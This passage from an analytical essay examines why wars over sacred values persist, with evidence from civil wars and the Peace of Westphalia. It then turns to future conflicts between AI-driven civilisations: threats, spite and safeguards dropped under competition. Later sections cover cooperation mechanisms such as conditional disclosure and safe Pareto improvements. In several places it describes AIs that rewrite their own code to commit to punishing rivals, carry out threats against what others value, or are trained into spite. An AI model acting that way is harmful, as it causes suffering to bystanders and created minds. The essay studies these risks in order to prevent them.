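Sheikh and colleagues call some of this evidence preliminary, and they had not yet run these two studies on Israelis. They also think that an ordinary issue can become sacred during a long conflict, especially if people feel threatened and leaders connect the issue with religious ritual. That fits Hassner's claim about land and suggests that early settlements are easier, because after decades of war people may see a compromise as a betrayal when they would once have seen it as just a bad bargain.

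### Whether wars over beliefs last longer

Testing whether sacred values prolong actual wars requires historical evidence rather than surveys, and most of that evidence concerns civil wars. *Fighting with Faith* (Svensson 2007) examined the pairs of governments and rebel groups that fought each other between 1989 and 2003. If either side made explicitly religious demands, the pair was significantly less likely to end its war by negotiation. But it made no difference whether the two sides belonged to different religions. Svensson's explanation is that people who base a demand on a religious tradition come to see the issue as indivisible.

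The evidence on religious identity is mixed. According to E-International Relations, a 2003 study by Leng and Regan of more than 700 mediation attempts between 1945 and 1995 found that mediators had less success when the two sides had different religions. But *Peace Duration after Ethnic Civil Wars* (2016), which covers every ethnic civil war that began and ended between 1950 and 2006, finds no sign that peace lasts longer between groups that share a religion. Different beliefs may make talks more awkward, but the sides' demands appear to matter more for whether they settle.

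Religious demands have become common in civil wars. In *Getting Religion Right in Civil Wars*, Toft (2021) counts 28 civil wars under way at the end of 2014, and religion was a central or peripheral issue in 20. It is harder to tell what religion contributed to each war. In *Getting Religion Wrong*, Bormann, Cederman and Vogt (2024) reviewed the 41 wars since 1945 in which Toft considers religion central, and found that its role was ambiguous or disputed in 19 by Toft's own documentation. The insurgency in Iraq after 2003, for example, began mainly with former members of the secular Ba'ath party, and jihadists later took it over.

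Bormann and colleagues also compared religious divisions with linguistic ones. Religious differences were no more likely than linguistic ones to lead to armed conflict in any of their four main analyses, and were less likely to in two. This result concerns how conflicts start, not how long they last.

Basedau, Deitch and Zellman (2022), in *Rebels with a Cause*, recorded the ideological claims of rebels and governments in armed conflicts within states from 1946 to 2017 and found that conflicts with such claims lasted longer. During the Cold War this was mainly true of secular ideologies, and since then religious ideology has become more important. But ideology made little difference to how intense the fighting was. Rebels' involvement in crime predicted intensity better.

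A civil war can last longer because the rebels are well organised, whether or not the sides could compromise. Balcells and Kalyvas (2025), in *Ideology and Revolution in Civil Wars*, find that wars involving revolutionary socialist rebels were longer and deadlier than other civil wars, although these rebels won no more often. They attribute this to disciplined organisations that combined political and military work and had close ties with civilians.

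*Did Marxism Make a Difference?* reports that wars with Marxist rebels were more likely than others to end in a negotiated compromise, possibly because commanders who can make their fighters obey in war can also make them respect a ceasefire. That finding is nearly the opposite of Svensson's result for religious demands, so strong beliefs don't have a single effect on whether wars end in agreement.

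Walter's paper *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* supports Powell's view even more strongly. Between 1940 and 1990, negotiators settled 55 per cent of wars between states but only 20 per cent of civil wars. Talks to end civil wars always succeeded when an outside power promised to enforce the settlement, whatever the two sides' goals, ideology or ethnicity, and usually failed without such a promise. If contested values were indivisible, a guarantor should not have helped so much. Outside powers may have preferred to guarantee deals that were already likely to work, which would exaggerate the effect of guarantees, but this is unlikely to account for all of it.

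Most of this research leaves the direction of cause uncertain. Rebels who are losing, or governments that fear for their survival, may adopt religious demands to attract support. Toft's *Getting Religion?* (2007) calls this "religious outbidding" and uses it to help explain why Islam was involved in so many civil wars between 1940 and 2000. Bormann and colleagues looked for outbidding among organisations in Muslim-majority and Arab countries and found no evidence that it drives armed conflict there. Even so, leaders can adopt a creed for advantage in one war and out of conviction in another, and a dataset that records only their public demands can't distinguish the two.

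### The Thirty Years' War

The Thirty Years' War mixed religion and power on a large scale. It began in May 1618, when Protestant nobles in Prague threw two Catholic governors and their secretary out of a castle window, and it ended with the Peace of Westphalia in October 1648. Estimates of the dead commonly range from 4.5 to 8 million, most of them killed by disease and hunger. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mainly German states where most of the fighting took place, may have lost 15 to 35 per cent of its population.

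The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 divided the Holy Roman Empire between Catholics and Lutherans by letting most princes choose either faith for their own lands. It prevented a general religious war there for 63 years, but it left out the Calvinists, and the two sides never agreed on who owned the church lands that Protestants took over afterwards. By 1629 the Catholic emperor Ferdinand II was winning the war that followed, which put him in a position to order Protestants to give back all the church land they had taken since 1552. The order alarmed even Lutheran princes who had stayed loyal to him, and several of them later joined an invading Swedish army.

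Religion alone explains the start of the war better than its length. Allies often belonged to different churches. Lutheran Saxony helped Ferdinand put down the Protestant revolt in Bohemia. Catholic France, under Cardinal Richelieu, paid Lutheran Sweden to fight him and entered the war openly in 1635. That year Ferdinand made peace with Saxony and suspended his order about church land for 40 years, and most of the German princes accepted these terms. But the war went on for another 13 years, largely because France and Sweden wanted land, money and a weaker Habsburg dynasty, to which both the emperor and the king of Spain belonged.

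The negotiators at Westphalia did not try to settle which church was right. They divided property, offices and rights of worship:

- In most of the Empire, each church got back the property and public worship it had on 1 January 1624. This date was a compromise between earlier years that suited the Protestants and later ones that suited the Catholics.
- Calvinism gained legal recognition alongside Catholicism and Lutheranism.
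- A prince who changed his religion could no longer make his subjects change theirs.
- When the imperial parliament dealt with religion, Catholics and Protestants met separately and had to agree, so neither could outvote the other.
- In the city of Augsburg, Catholics and Lutherans shared public offices equally. In the bishopric of Osnabrück, a Catholic bishop and a Lutheran prince took turns to rule.

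Osnabrück shows one way around the problem of the temple, because the two sides took turns ruling a territory they could not split. Such an arrangement relies heavily on promises, since each church had to hand the territory to the other when its ruler died.

The settlement had gaps. The emperor refused to grant most of these rights in his own family's lands, and the archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants in the early 1730s. Pope Innocent X condemned the treaty, but the signatories had agreed beforehand to disregard any such protest. Still, the division largely held until the last years of the Empire, which dissolved in 1806. France and Sweden guaranteed the settlement, which fits Walter's finding about outside enforcement.

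This worked even though many Catholics and Protestants wanted much more than to be left alone. They believed that heresy in the next town was leading their neighbours to eternal damnation, which is at least as serious as any harm Tomasik's welfarists see in forests. They accepted the division only after three decades in which neither side could impose its faith on the whole Empire.

### Other minds and longer lives

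All of this evidence comes from humans, and some of it may depend on human psychology. Sheikh and colleagues suggest that sacred values help a group stay together when its members are tempted to give up, without the effort of watching and punishing everyone. A thousand copies of the same machine might not need sacred values for this. But machines could refuse to trade for other reasons. For example, a designer might make a machine unwilling to give up a particular claim so that nobody would try to bargain for it.

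A machine might rank holding the temple above any amount of anything else. Because it judges only outcomes, an offer of money would not insult it, and it could accept a lottery for the temple. But it would ignore every loss in a war that left the temple standing, even the destruction of whole cities. Its d is therefore zero, and a lottery is no better for it than a war at the same odds. If both sides are like this, and each puts its own chance of winning even 1 percentage point higher than its rival puts it, no lottery can satisfy both.

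Ginges's participants refused money but became less hostile when the other side apologised or gave up a sacred claim of its own. An apology would do nothing for a machine that cared only about who held the temple. The machine's lack of outrage would remove one obstacle to peace, but the gestures that help humans compromise over sacred values might no longer work.

Much longer lives could also make these disputes more persistent, though human disputes can already outlast the people who began them. In Sheikh and colleagues' study, 84 per cent of the Palestinian teenagers considered the right of return sacred, although the oldest was born more than 40 years after the events of 1948. If people can hold a claim inherited from their grandparents this strongly, a mind that remembers the loss itself and can preserve its own goals might keep the claim indefinitely.

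The length of past wars gives little idea of how long such a mind would fight, because human armies run out of money, recruits and patience, and nobody has observed a war in which none of these could run out. According to figures that Powell cites, the 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. Civil wars have been longer, and of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least a decade. Even if ideology doubled the length of a ten-year war, the war would still be very short compared with a million years.

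Civil wars may also make contested values seem harder to divide than they would be in space. The two sides in a civil war usually have to live in the same country afterwards, often under one government, while rivals in space could settle in different galaxies. But those rivals might lack a guarantor close enough to enforce a settlement. France and Sweden guaranteed the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. France bordered the Holy Roman Empire and Sweden gained land inside it, so both could send troops within weeks or months if someone broke the peace.

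## How such conflicts would cause suffering

Dissipation measures what the fighters lose by their own standards. It leaves out harm to bystanders, unless one of the fighters cares about them, and the pain of any soldiers or created minds that the two sides treat as equipment. Each side's expected gain of zero in an evenly matched war of attrition therefore counts only what matters to the two sides.

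Death tolls can understate the suffering a regime causes. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), an essay on movements such as Nazism and totalitarian communism, gives the example of North Korea. The regime has killed a few hundred thousand people in recent decades, far fewer than the worst regimes of the last century, but most of the country's 26 million people live in misery.

### Why a wasteful war may not be a worse one

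Suppose each unit of resources would support ten happy lives and one miserable one, and a war destroys 50 units. The war then prevents 500 happy lives and 50 miserable ones. Someone who gives both kinds of life equal weight sees a large loss. Someone who gives a miserable life ten times the weight of a happy one sees no net loss. Someone who cares only about suffering sees an improvement, unless the war caused more misery than those 50 lives would have contained.

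Settling space might create a lot of suffering. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that it would cause more suffering than it prevents, not counting happiness. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy. Settlers who captured more could run far more minds, and some of them would probably suffer. If Tomasik is right, a war that ruined uninhabited galaxies might reduce total suffering. He doesn't recommend trying to stop settlement, and thinks people with his values would achieve more by cooperating with those who want to settle space.

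A humane faction might try to reduce suffering by settling space before a crueller rival, but this helps only if the rival is likely enough to come otherwise. In one of Tomasik's examples, humane settlers have an even chance of keeping control of their colonies. They would cause half as much suffering as aliens if they kept control, and as much as aliens if they lost it. On average, they would cause 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 times as much suffering as the aliens. Going first therefore helps only if the aliens were more than 75 per cent likely to come otherwise, a probability Tomasik finds hard to justify.

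### Harm in the fighting and minds made for war

Much of the harm in past wars fell on civilians, as with the disease and hunger of the Thirty Years' War. A future war could also hurt minds that exist only because of it.

Suppose both sides fight with machines that feel pain, and neither side counts that pain as a loss. In the symmetric war of attrition, the two sides together spend V on average, however fast they spend it. If they spend it all on these machines, and each unit of resources produces s years of pain, the war causes sV years of pain on average. If each machine needed only a tenth of the resources, the two sides would still spend V on average, but ten times as many machines would suffer.

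Suffering might also occur inside the software. Tomasik uses the term "suffering subroutines" for parts of a larger program that work enough like the pain processes in our brains to count as suffering. An AI might run huge numbers of them because they are useful, whether or not it is fighting.

Planning for battles could cause further suffering. Game-playing programs often choose a move by playing out many possible continuations, and Tomasik expects military AIs to use much better versions of this method. To predict a battle accurately, they might have to simulate it in detail, including the minds that take part. If a side simulated each battle a million times before fighting it, and the simulated soldiers could feel, nearly all the suffering would occur in the simulations.

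A settlement might not prevent suffering. Clifton and colleagues suggest that the only way to learn how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight may be to simulate what it would do in many situations. Rivals might then have to simulate their war to agree on a peace. But nobody knows whether simulated soldiers would feel anything, and planners might find methods that need less detail.

### Threats against what the other side values

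A threat is a promise to do something the other side hates unless they give in. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he considers worthless. Whether Bob gives up the resources or refuses and the animals suffer, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

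Once Bob has refused, Alice gains nothing by hurting the animals. But Bob has no reason to pay if he expects her to back down, so she may bind herself in advance, for example by building a machine that will carry out the threat automatically. Suppose she demands 10 units of resources, carrying out the threat would take 5, and she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Bob will refuse. Her expected gain is

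0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7

She therefore makes the threat, although she expects to carry it out one time in five.

If Alice demands d units of resources from Bob, and carrying out her threat to hurt animals would take k units, she gains on average from making the threat whenever the chance that he refuses is below d/(d + k). With d = 10 and k = 5, that limit is two thirds. If hurting the animals took only 1 unit, it would be about 91 per cent. Where causing suffering takes few resources, a rational agent could therefore make threats that it expects to carry out most of the time. This assumes that Bob can't retaliate and that Alice doesn't mind losing him as a trading partner.

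Bob may refuse because giving in would invite more threats. He might commit never to give in, but this protects the animals only if Alice finds out before she commits to carrying out her threat. Clifton and colleagues warn that better ways of making binding promises could lead agents to commit to threats more often, and so increase losses overall.

Commitments meant to stop bullying can also lead to war. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, imagines two AIs that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One considers it bullying to demand more than Nash's rule allows. The other judges bullying by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal its rival would accept. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

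The disagreement could be very small. For Tomasik's ecologists and welfarists at even odds, Nash's rule gives the welfarists 60.76 points out of 100, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives them 60.80. If the ecologists had committed to the first rule and the welfarists to the second, they would go to war over a difference of 0.04 points.

Kokotajlo adds that if a machine with good values got into fights like this, we would wish we had built a paperclip maximiser instead. An enemy would threaten whatever the machine cares about, and it would be better for that to be paperclips than people.

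Forethought is concerned that even a small risk of executed threats could remove much of the future's value. Suppose 99 per cent of resources go to good uses and 1 per cent to carrying out threats. If each unit spent on threats does 10 times as much harm as a unit put to good use does good, the total value is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, close to the value of 1 for a future without threats. If it does 100 times as much harm, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the harm outweighs the good.

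Such a high ratio is plausible. Some terrible things may take far fewer resources to create than anything good enough to make up for them, and on many moral views suffering counts for more than happiness. Some views also cap how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract.

Threats could do damage even if nobody carried them out. In an essay for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and so might lose most of their resources to people who are more willing. It isn't clear that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or that such a system would last. MacAskill thinks threats might be quite hard to prevent.

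They acknowledge that they haven't studied threats in much depth. Very little has been written publicly about the subject, partly because people worry that discussing it will encourage threats.

### Cruelty for its own sake

Alice would rather not carry out her threat, but some agents might want their rivals to suffer. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent might want to hurt everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those it thinks have wronged it.

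Spite makes war more attractive as well as more cruel. In the worked example from Fearon's model, both sides preferred any deal giving A a share between 0.4 and 0.8 to war. If each side values a loss to its rival half as much as an equal gain for itself, this range shrinks to between 0.53 and 0.67. If each values its rival's loss as much as an equal gain for itself, only a share of 0.6 remains, and both sides are indifferent between that deal and war.

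Spite can also benefit those who have it, because rivals may concede more to someone who seems ready to fight no matter how much they would lose. Macé and colleagues worry that AI training could favour spite for this reason, or because developers select whichever system does best relative to the others, and a system can improve its rank by hurting its competitors.

Few humans want to hurt everyone regardless of circumstances, but the desire for revenge is nearly universal, and hatred of outsiders has played a large part in genocides. Research on revenge suggests that people often don't think about deterrence when they punish, so they may punish far more than deterrence requires.

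*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy inflicting suffering, from fanatics, who may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on "wrongdoers". Fanatics may be more dangerous because they can attract mass followings. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, though it acknowledges many of its classifications are debatable.

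The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. The strictest count includes only respondents who agreed that we should create hell if it didn't exist, chose "forever" as the length of time evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this. This group made up 11 to 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

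Endorsing a hell in a survey is very different from building one, and many of these respondents might recoil if they saw what they had asked for. But even a small minority who still wanted it could matter if one of them won a war for control of the future. The end of the war would not end this kind of suffering, because the victims would then be in the winner's power.

### Safeguards dropped under competition

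Even kind rivals may neglect the minds they create if kindness puts them at a disadvantage. Suppose two sides have equal military budgets, and one spends 10 per cent of its budget on protecting its machines from pain. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spent on fighting, the protective side's chance falls from 50 to about 47 per cent. If the side that spends more on fighting always wins, the protective side's chance falls to zero. The pressure to drop safeguards is therefore greatest where a small lead decides the war.

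Tomasik compares AI developers to hockey players who support a rule requiring helmets but choose not to wear them when there is no rule. Rival developers might similarly welcome a law protecting machines from suffering, as long as it applied to everyone. He finds it hard to imagine humane concerns mattering much in a competitive "Wild West".

Competition could also change the winner's values. Tomasik credits Caspar Oesterheld with suggesting that an AI in sole control of Earth might still fear aliens, and so might hurry to build more powerful successors without being able to check that they shared its goals. If preventing suffering were one of those goals, the successors might drop that goal.

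### Tomasik's lower-bound estimate

In *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* (2014), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik tried to estimate how much suffering one person could prevent by working on international cooperation for a year. He multiplied a series of guesses, most of them probabilities that assume the earlier steps have happened. He chose values lower than he thought likely.

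| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Humanity survives the next few centuries, leaving aside dangers from AI | 40% |
| It develops strong AI in that time | 20% |
| The AI embodies human values | 5% |
| Those values then last indefinitely | 5% |
| Nations would by default compete to build the first such AI | 10% |
| A very large campaign would turn the competition into compromise | 10% |
| One year of work as a share of that campaign | 1 in 10 billion |
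| Share of future suffering that compromise would prevent | 1 in 1,000 |
| The difference between the nations' values would be permanent | 10% |
| Discount because the work might backfire | 0.3 |

The campaign would employ one in 100 of the world's 5 billion workers for 200 years, which makes 10 billion years of work. Tomasik assumes that each year contributes equally.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from an example with two superpowers. One would cause an amount of suffering X if it controlled the future, and the other would cause 1.02X. If they have equal chances of winning, the expected amount is 1.01X. Tomasik supposes that a compromise would reduce this to 1.009X, because the first steps to reduce suffering take the fewest resources. The discount of 0.3 is the difference between an assumed 65 per cent chance that the work promotes cooperation and an assumed 35 per cent chance that it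 does equal harm.

The product of all ten numbers is 6 × 10^−21, the share of future suffering that one year of work would prevent.

To estimate the total suffering at stake, Tomasik starts with Nick Bostrom's figure of 10^48 years of experience in the Virgo Supercluster, from 10^38 people living for 10 billion years. He assumes that only 10^−5 of this experience is negative and that the chance of a future this large is 10^−8. He then multiplies by 10^−10, because it seems incredible that we should be among the few people able to influence so many others. This leaves

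10^48 × 10^−5 × 10^−8 × 10^−10 = 10^25

years of suffering. Multiplying by 6 × 10^−21 gives 60,000 years of suffering prevented per year of work, or about one year of suffering for every two minutes.

The result depends heavily on two guesses that are especially hard to support: the 10^−10 discount for our improbable influence and the 65 per cent chance that the work helps. The table shows how the result changes when these guesses change and everything else stays the same.

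| Chance that the work helps | Influence discount 10^−15 | Influence discount 10^−10 | Influence discount 10^−5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.6 years prevented | 60,000 prevented | 6 billion prevented |
| 51% | 0.04 prevented | 4,000 prevented | 400 million prevented |
| 50% | none | none | none |
| 45% | 0.2 added | 20,000 added | 2 billion added |

Tomasik mentions the figure of 6 billion to show how imprecise the estimate is. The chance of helping matters even more, because it determines whether the work prevents suffering or adds to it. He gives the example of activists whose changes to nuclear policy make deterrence less stable. If most work on cooperation backfired this way, his "lower bound" would be too high.

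He calls his settings "noisy and arbitrary" and doesn't want anyone to compare the result with ordinary estimates of what a charity achieves per dollar. He also notes that if physics allowed infinite computation, the same method would imply that every second of the work prevented infinite suffering. He puts more trust in the general idea that cooperation leaves later generations better able to deal with problems nobody can foresee.

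The estimate also leaves out nearly all the suffering caused by war itself, including from battles, threats that are carried out and the neglect of soldiers. It only compares a future under one superpower's values with a future under a compromise.

### How likely very bad outcomes are

Extremely good futures may be much more likely than extremely bad ones, because people will try to bring about good futures and hardly anyone wants a universe full of suffering for its own sake. An extremely bad future would require things to go wrong in very specific ways, and most failures would leave the universe empty or mediocre. The argument is weaker for less extreme outcomes, and it seems reasonable to treat moderately good and moderately bad futures as about equally likely.

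Threats could give one side a specific reason to cause suffering, even if it doesn't want suffering for its own sake. It only has to look for whatever the other side hates most, which could be suffering. Suffering could also be a by-product that no one wants. Tomasik thinks even an AI that only wants to make paperclips might experiment on sentient creatures and use sentient robots to run its factories.

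Kokotajlo argues that AIs might carry out terrible threats even if people today rarely do. An AI could bind itself by changing its own code, and some AIs may be harder to punish and have less reason to care about their reputation. He also points out that brutal threats and costly fights do happen among humans, especially where there is no government. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, and Clifton and colleagues think it quite unlikely that an agent would be so spiteful or unforgiving that no deal could be better for it than conflict.

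*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that technology will make deliberate harm more important. Disease and famine kill a much smaller share of people than they did in 1800, and a civilisation with nearly complete control over nature would get whatever its most powerful members wanted. On this view, how well people fare would depend more on whether kind people or fanatics win.

People who agreed on all these probabilities could still worry about different outcomes. Suppose an extremely good future is 100 times as likely as an extremely bad one of the same size. Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight would expect the good to far exceed the bad, but someone who gives extreme suffering 1,000 times the weight of extreme happiness would expect the opposite. MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential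 value. His estimate leaves out the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, an omission he calls "a big caveat".

A mostly good future could still contain an enormous amount of suffering. Tomasik assumes in his estimate that only one hundred-thousandth of all experience is negative. A future with 10^48 years of experience would then contain 10^43 years of suffering.

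## What trade and cooperation could do

A remedy for one cause of war may do nothing about another. An outside enforcer doesn't help when both sides feel sure of winning, and sharing every military secret doesn't reassure a side that expects its rival, once strong enough, to break the peace.

### Settling before anyone leaves

One round of talks across the Virgo Supercluster would take 110 million years, so Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide the universe is before anyone launches the first self-replicating probes. The factions could each take their own region, or agree on one plan and load it onto every probe.

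A joint plan can be worth more to both sides than dividing the galaxies. Suppose the deep ecologists and the animal welfarists each take half the galaxies and run them as they like. Each side then gets 50 out of 100, which is also its expected value from an even fight that destroys nothing. If every galaxy instead follows a compromise on Tomasik's curve, E = 100 − W²/100, where E and W are the ecologists' and welfarists' scores, both sides can get about 62. A joint plan also removes one way to cheat. A faction with its own region could send probes across the border, and nobody might notice for millions of years. If all the probes carried the same instructions, it would gain nothing by doing this.

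Both arrangements depend on values staying fixed, but a joint plan depends on this more than a division does. A division can survive almost any change in values within a region if the inhabitants still respect the border, while a joint plan works only where the inhabitants keep following it. If each galaxy had a 1 per cent chance of abandoning the plan every 100 million years, about 37 per cent would still be following it after 10 billion years. Neither arrangement would bind aliens who took no part in it.

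Settling both factions in every galaxy would let them enforce a deal locally, but it would remove the protection of distance. Millidge expects defenders to have a large advantage between galaxies and only a small one between neighbouring stars, so a surprise attack would be more likely to work. The factions could also be evenly matched across the supercluster but not within each galaxy. If the ecologists were outgrowing the welfarists in Andromeda, the welfarists there would have a reason to attack before they became too weak.

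The factions could deter local massacres by threatening to retaliate elsewhere. If ecologists wiped out the welfarists in Andromeda, welfarists in the Milky Way could punish the ecologists living among them. But the news would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and the ecologists they punished would have had no part in the massacre.

### Inspection without helping the attacker

Inspection could settle a disagreement about who is stronger. In *Possible Ways to Promote Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) thinks openness is probably most important between governments, because it helps them enforce arms-control treaties. He mentions a paradox, which Leo Szilard pointed out in 1955, that a country not preparing a surprise attack might want to give foreign spies immunity, since its enemy may not believe anyone else who reports that no attack is being prepared.

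Inspectors and spies can also learn where to strike. In the earlier example of private information, a strong B expects 0.6 from a war (a 70 per cent chance of winning, less losses of 0.1), but A doesn't know that B is strong and offers only 0.3. Suppose B could prove its strength by letting A inspect its defences, but A would learn enough to cut B's chance of winning to 50 per cent. B would then expect only 0.4 from a war, and A would need to offer no more than that. Since B expects 0.6 if it fights without allowing the inspection, it does better to refuse the inspection and fight.

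B could instead agree to an inspection if A first commits to an offer. In the last row of the table, A promises B 0.7 if B proves it is strong, which splits the savings from avoiding war equally.

| What a strong B does | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its strength secret and fights | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Allows an inspection without conditions | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Allows an inspection after A binds itself to pay 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

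B prefers the last row to the other two, and A prefers it to war. A weak B, which has no strength to prove, still gets 0.3. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study agents that can reveal their secrets conditionally in this way. They prove that, under certain conditions, such agents can reach an outcome that wastes nothing, even when judged with all the secrets known, without needing a mediator.

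The arrangement in the table assumes that a weak B can't fake the proof and that A can't break its promise. The second assumption matters because, after the inspection, A would rather give up 0.4 than 0.7.

Computer programs that can read each other's code might be able to make such promises. In a version of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means disarming, each side gets 3 points if both disarm and 1 if both arm. A promise to disarm no matter what would invite the other side to arm. A program by McAfee, cited in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024), would disarm if the other side's code was identical to its own, and otherwise arm. A side facing this program gets 3 points if it submits the same program and at most 1 if it submits anything else, so if both sides submit it, neither has a reason to switch.

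Two programs that differed by a single character would both arm. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that such schemes require agents to reveal their commitments or source code, which may be impractical and may leave them with incompatible commitments. Two sides a light-year apart could also commit to incompatible demands and not find out for a year.

### Making a breakdown less harmful

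Rivals who might fail to reach an agreement could still agree in advance on what happens if they do fail. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who send representatives to bargain for them, starting with two imaginary countries in a dispute over a desert. They look for changes that make at least one side better off and neither worse off (Pareto improvements), without anyone having to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

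Suppose countries A and B each send an envoy, who can either demand the whole desert or offer to share it. The first number in each cell is what A gets.

| | B's envoy demands | B's envoy offers to share |
|---|---|---|
| **A's envoy demands** | War: −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **A's envoy offers to share** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

In one equilibrium, each envoy makes the demand a quarter of the time. Demanding is then worth ¼ × (−3) + ¾ × 2 = 0.75, and offering to share is worth ¾ × 1 = 0.75, so neither envoy can do better by switching. Both make the demand, and war follows, one time in 16.

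The two governments could agree to replace the war with a long lawsuit that is worth −1 to each. By itself, this makes both countries worse off, because the envoys have less to fear. Each envoy makes the demand half the time, a lawsuit follows one time in four, and each country expects only 0.5.

The governments therefore also tell their envoys to bargain as if a lawsuit were as bad as a war. The envoys then behave as they did before, but a breakdown does less damage, and each country's expected payoff is 0.875. The change is safe because it leaves neither country worse off, however the envoys would have bargained. Each country gains 2 if they would always have clashed, and nothing changes if they would never have clashed.

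This works only if each government can check the other's instructions. If A secretly told its envoy what a lawsuit really costs, the envoy would always make the demand, and A would expect 1.25 instead of 0.875. Suitable changes can also be hard to find. Under some assumptions about how representatives play, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the search is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In a follow-up, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), they consider a principal who chooses which game the others will play, as a mediator between two civilisations might.

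DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé ask whether agents who do have beliefs about their rivals would accept such changes. In their version, each side submits a program with a normal bargaining plan and a rule for improving on bad outcomes:

1. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their normal plans.
2. If the result would be wasteful, each program uses its rule to name an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
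3. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their normal plans.

A side might fear that its willingness to renegotiate would encourage its rival to demand more. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that each side is certain the other won't punish it for renegotiating. Under this assumption, a side never expects to do worse by being willing to renegotiate. They acknowledge the framework is idealised, since it also assumes the programs can read each other's code precisely.

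The sides still have to agree on which improvement to make. DiGiovanni and colleagues solve part of this problem by letting each program specify a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's set. Under slightly stronger assumptions, each side can then count on doing at least as well as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if it can't be improved for one side without hurting the other.

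In one example, two AI assistants are choosing a time for a meeting between the people they represent. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and missing the meeting is worth nothing to either. Each person can count on 1, but a coin toss between the two times would be worth 2 to each on average.

The guarantee may be worthless when rivals can divide a prize in any proportion. Giving everything to the other side is then efficient too, so a side's worst efficient outcome is to get nothing, which is less than it would expect from many wars. DiGiovanni and colleagues also mention that the rivals could still replace a war with a lottery at the same odds, but both would have to accept the result.

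### Institutions that could enforce a deal

Shared institutions deal with the commitment problem directly. In the three-period example of shifting power, A attacked because B could not bind itself to hand over 0.68 after the first period. A court that could make B hand it over would have prevented the war.

A court that strong would also be worth capturing. Suppose A's supporters might take it over and leave B with nothing. B keeps 1.32 if they don't and expects 0.72 from a war, so B is still better off with the court as long as the risk of capture is below about 45 per cent. Accepting that risk may be reasonable for B, but capture could be disastrous for anyone else living under the court, especially if the new rulers could lock in their power.

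Tomasik hopes for a world government eventually, but also lists more modest steps that the political scientist Robert Keohane suggested. States can make rules clear, monitor compliance and specify penalties in advance. They can also keep a negotiating body in place between deals, as they did with the GATT trade agreements, so that later rounds take less effort. These steps concentrate less power than a world government would, but a strong state can ignore a penalty if nobody can impose it.

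Requiring each side to approve decisions in a separate vote, as the Peace of Westphalia did for religious questions, also limits an institution's power, but it lets either side stop the institution from acting at all.

### Tolerance and contact

If people came to sympathise with their rivals' values, they might not need an enforcer. Tomasik suggests that if everyone cared equally about ecosystems and animal welfare, they would choose roughly the policies that two equally strong factions, one for each cause, would agree on. Both factions should therefore welcome this blending of values in advance.

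A blend of two value systems can favour one side even when both move the same distance. On Tomasik's curve, people who gave E and W equal weight would choose W = 50 and E = 75. The welfarists would get only what they expected from an even fight, while the ecologists would get all the benefit. A careful faction might therefore resist blending. Tomasik also points out that some religious groups discourage close contact with outsiders because members might leave the faith.

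Research on contact between groups is mildly encouraging. Tomasik cites Wikipedia's account of a review of 515 studies, which found a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 between contact and the absence of conflict. This accounts for only 4 to 9 per cent of the variation, and it may partly reflect tolerant people seeking out contact. According to contact theory, people should also meet as equals and work towards a common goal. But the political scientist Robert Putnam found that more diverse communities sometimes have less trust.

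Contact may be hardest to arrange where it matters most. In the 1990s, a programme brought together young scholars and policymakers from India and Pakistan, two rivals with nuclear weapons. Both countries opposed it, and it closed because visas were hard to obtain.

Teaching people the logic of compromise could also backfire. Tomasik notes that people often contribute to a common fund by instinct but stop when they start calculating. He still thinks a better understanding of game theory would probably help, because rational agents will learn it eventually anyway.

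Dividing space early by treaty is in tension with relying on contact to soften values. The division lasts only if later generations keep the values of those who signed it, and a civilisation that locked in its goals to honour the treaty could no longer be persuaded to change them.

### Whether trade keeps the peace

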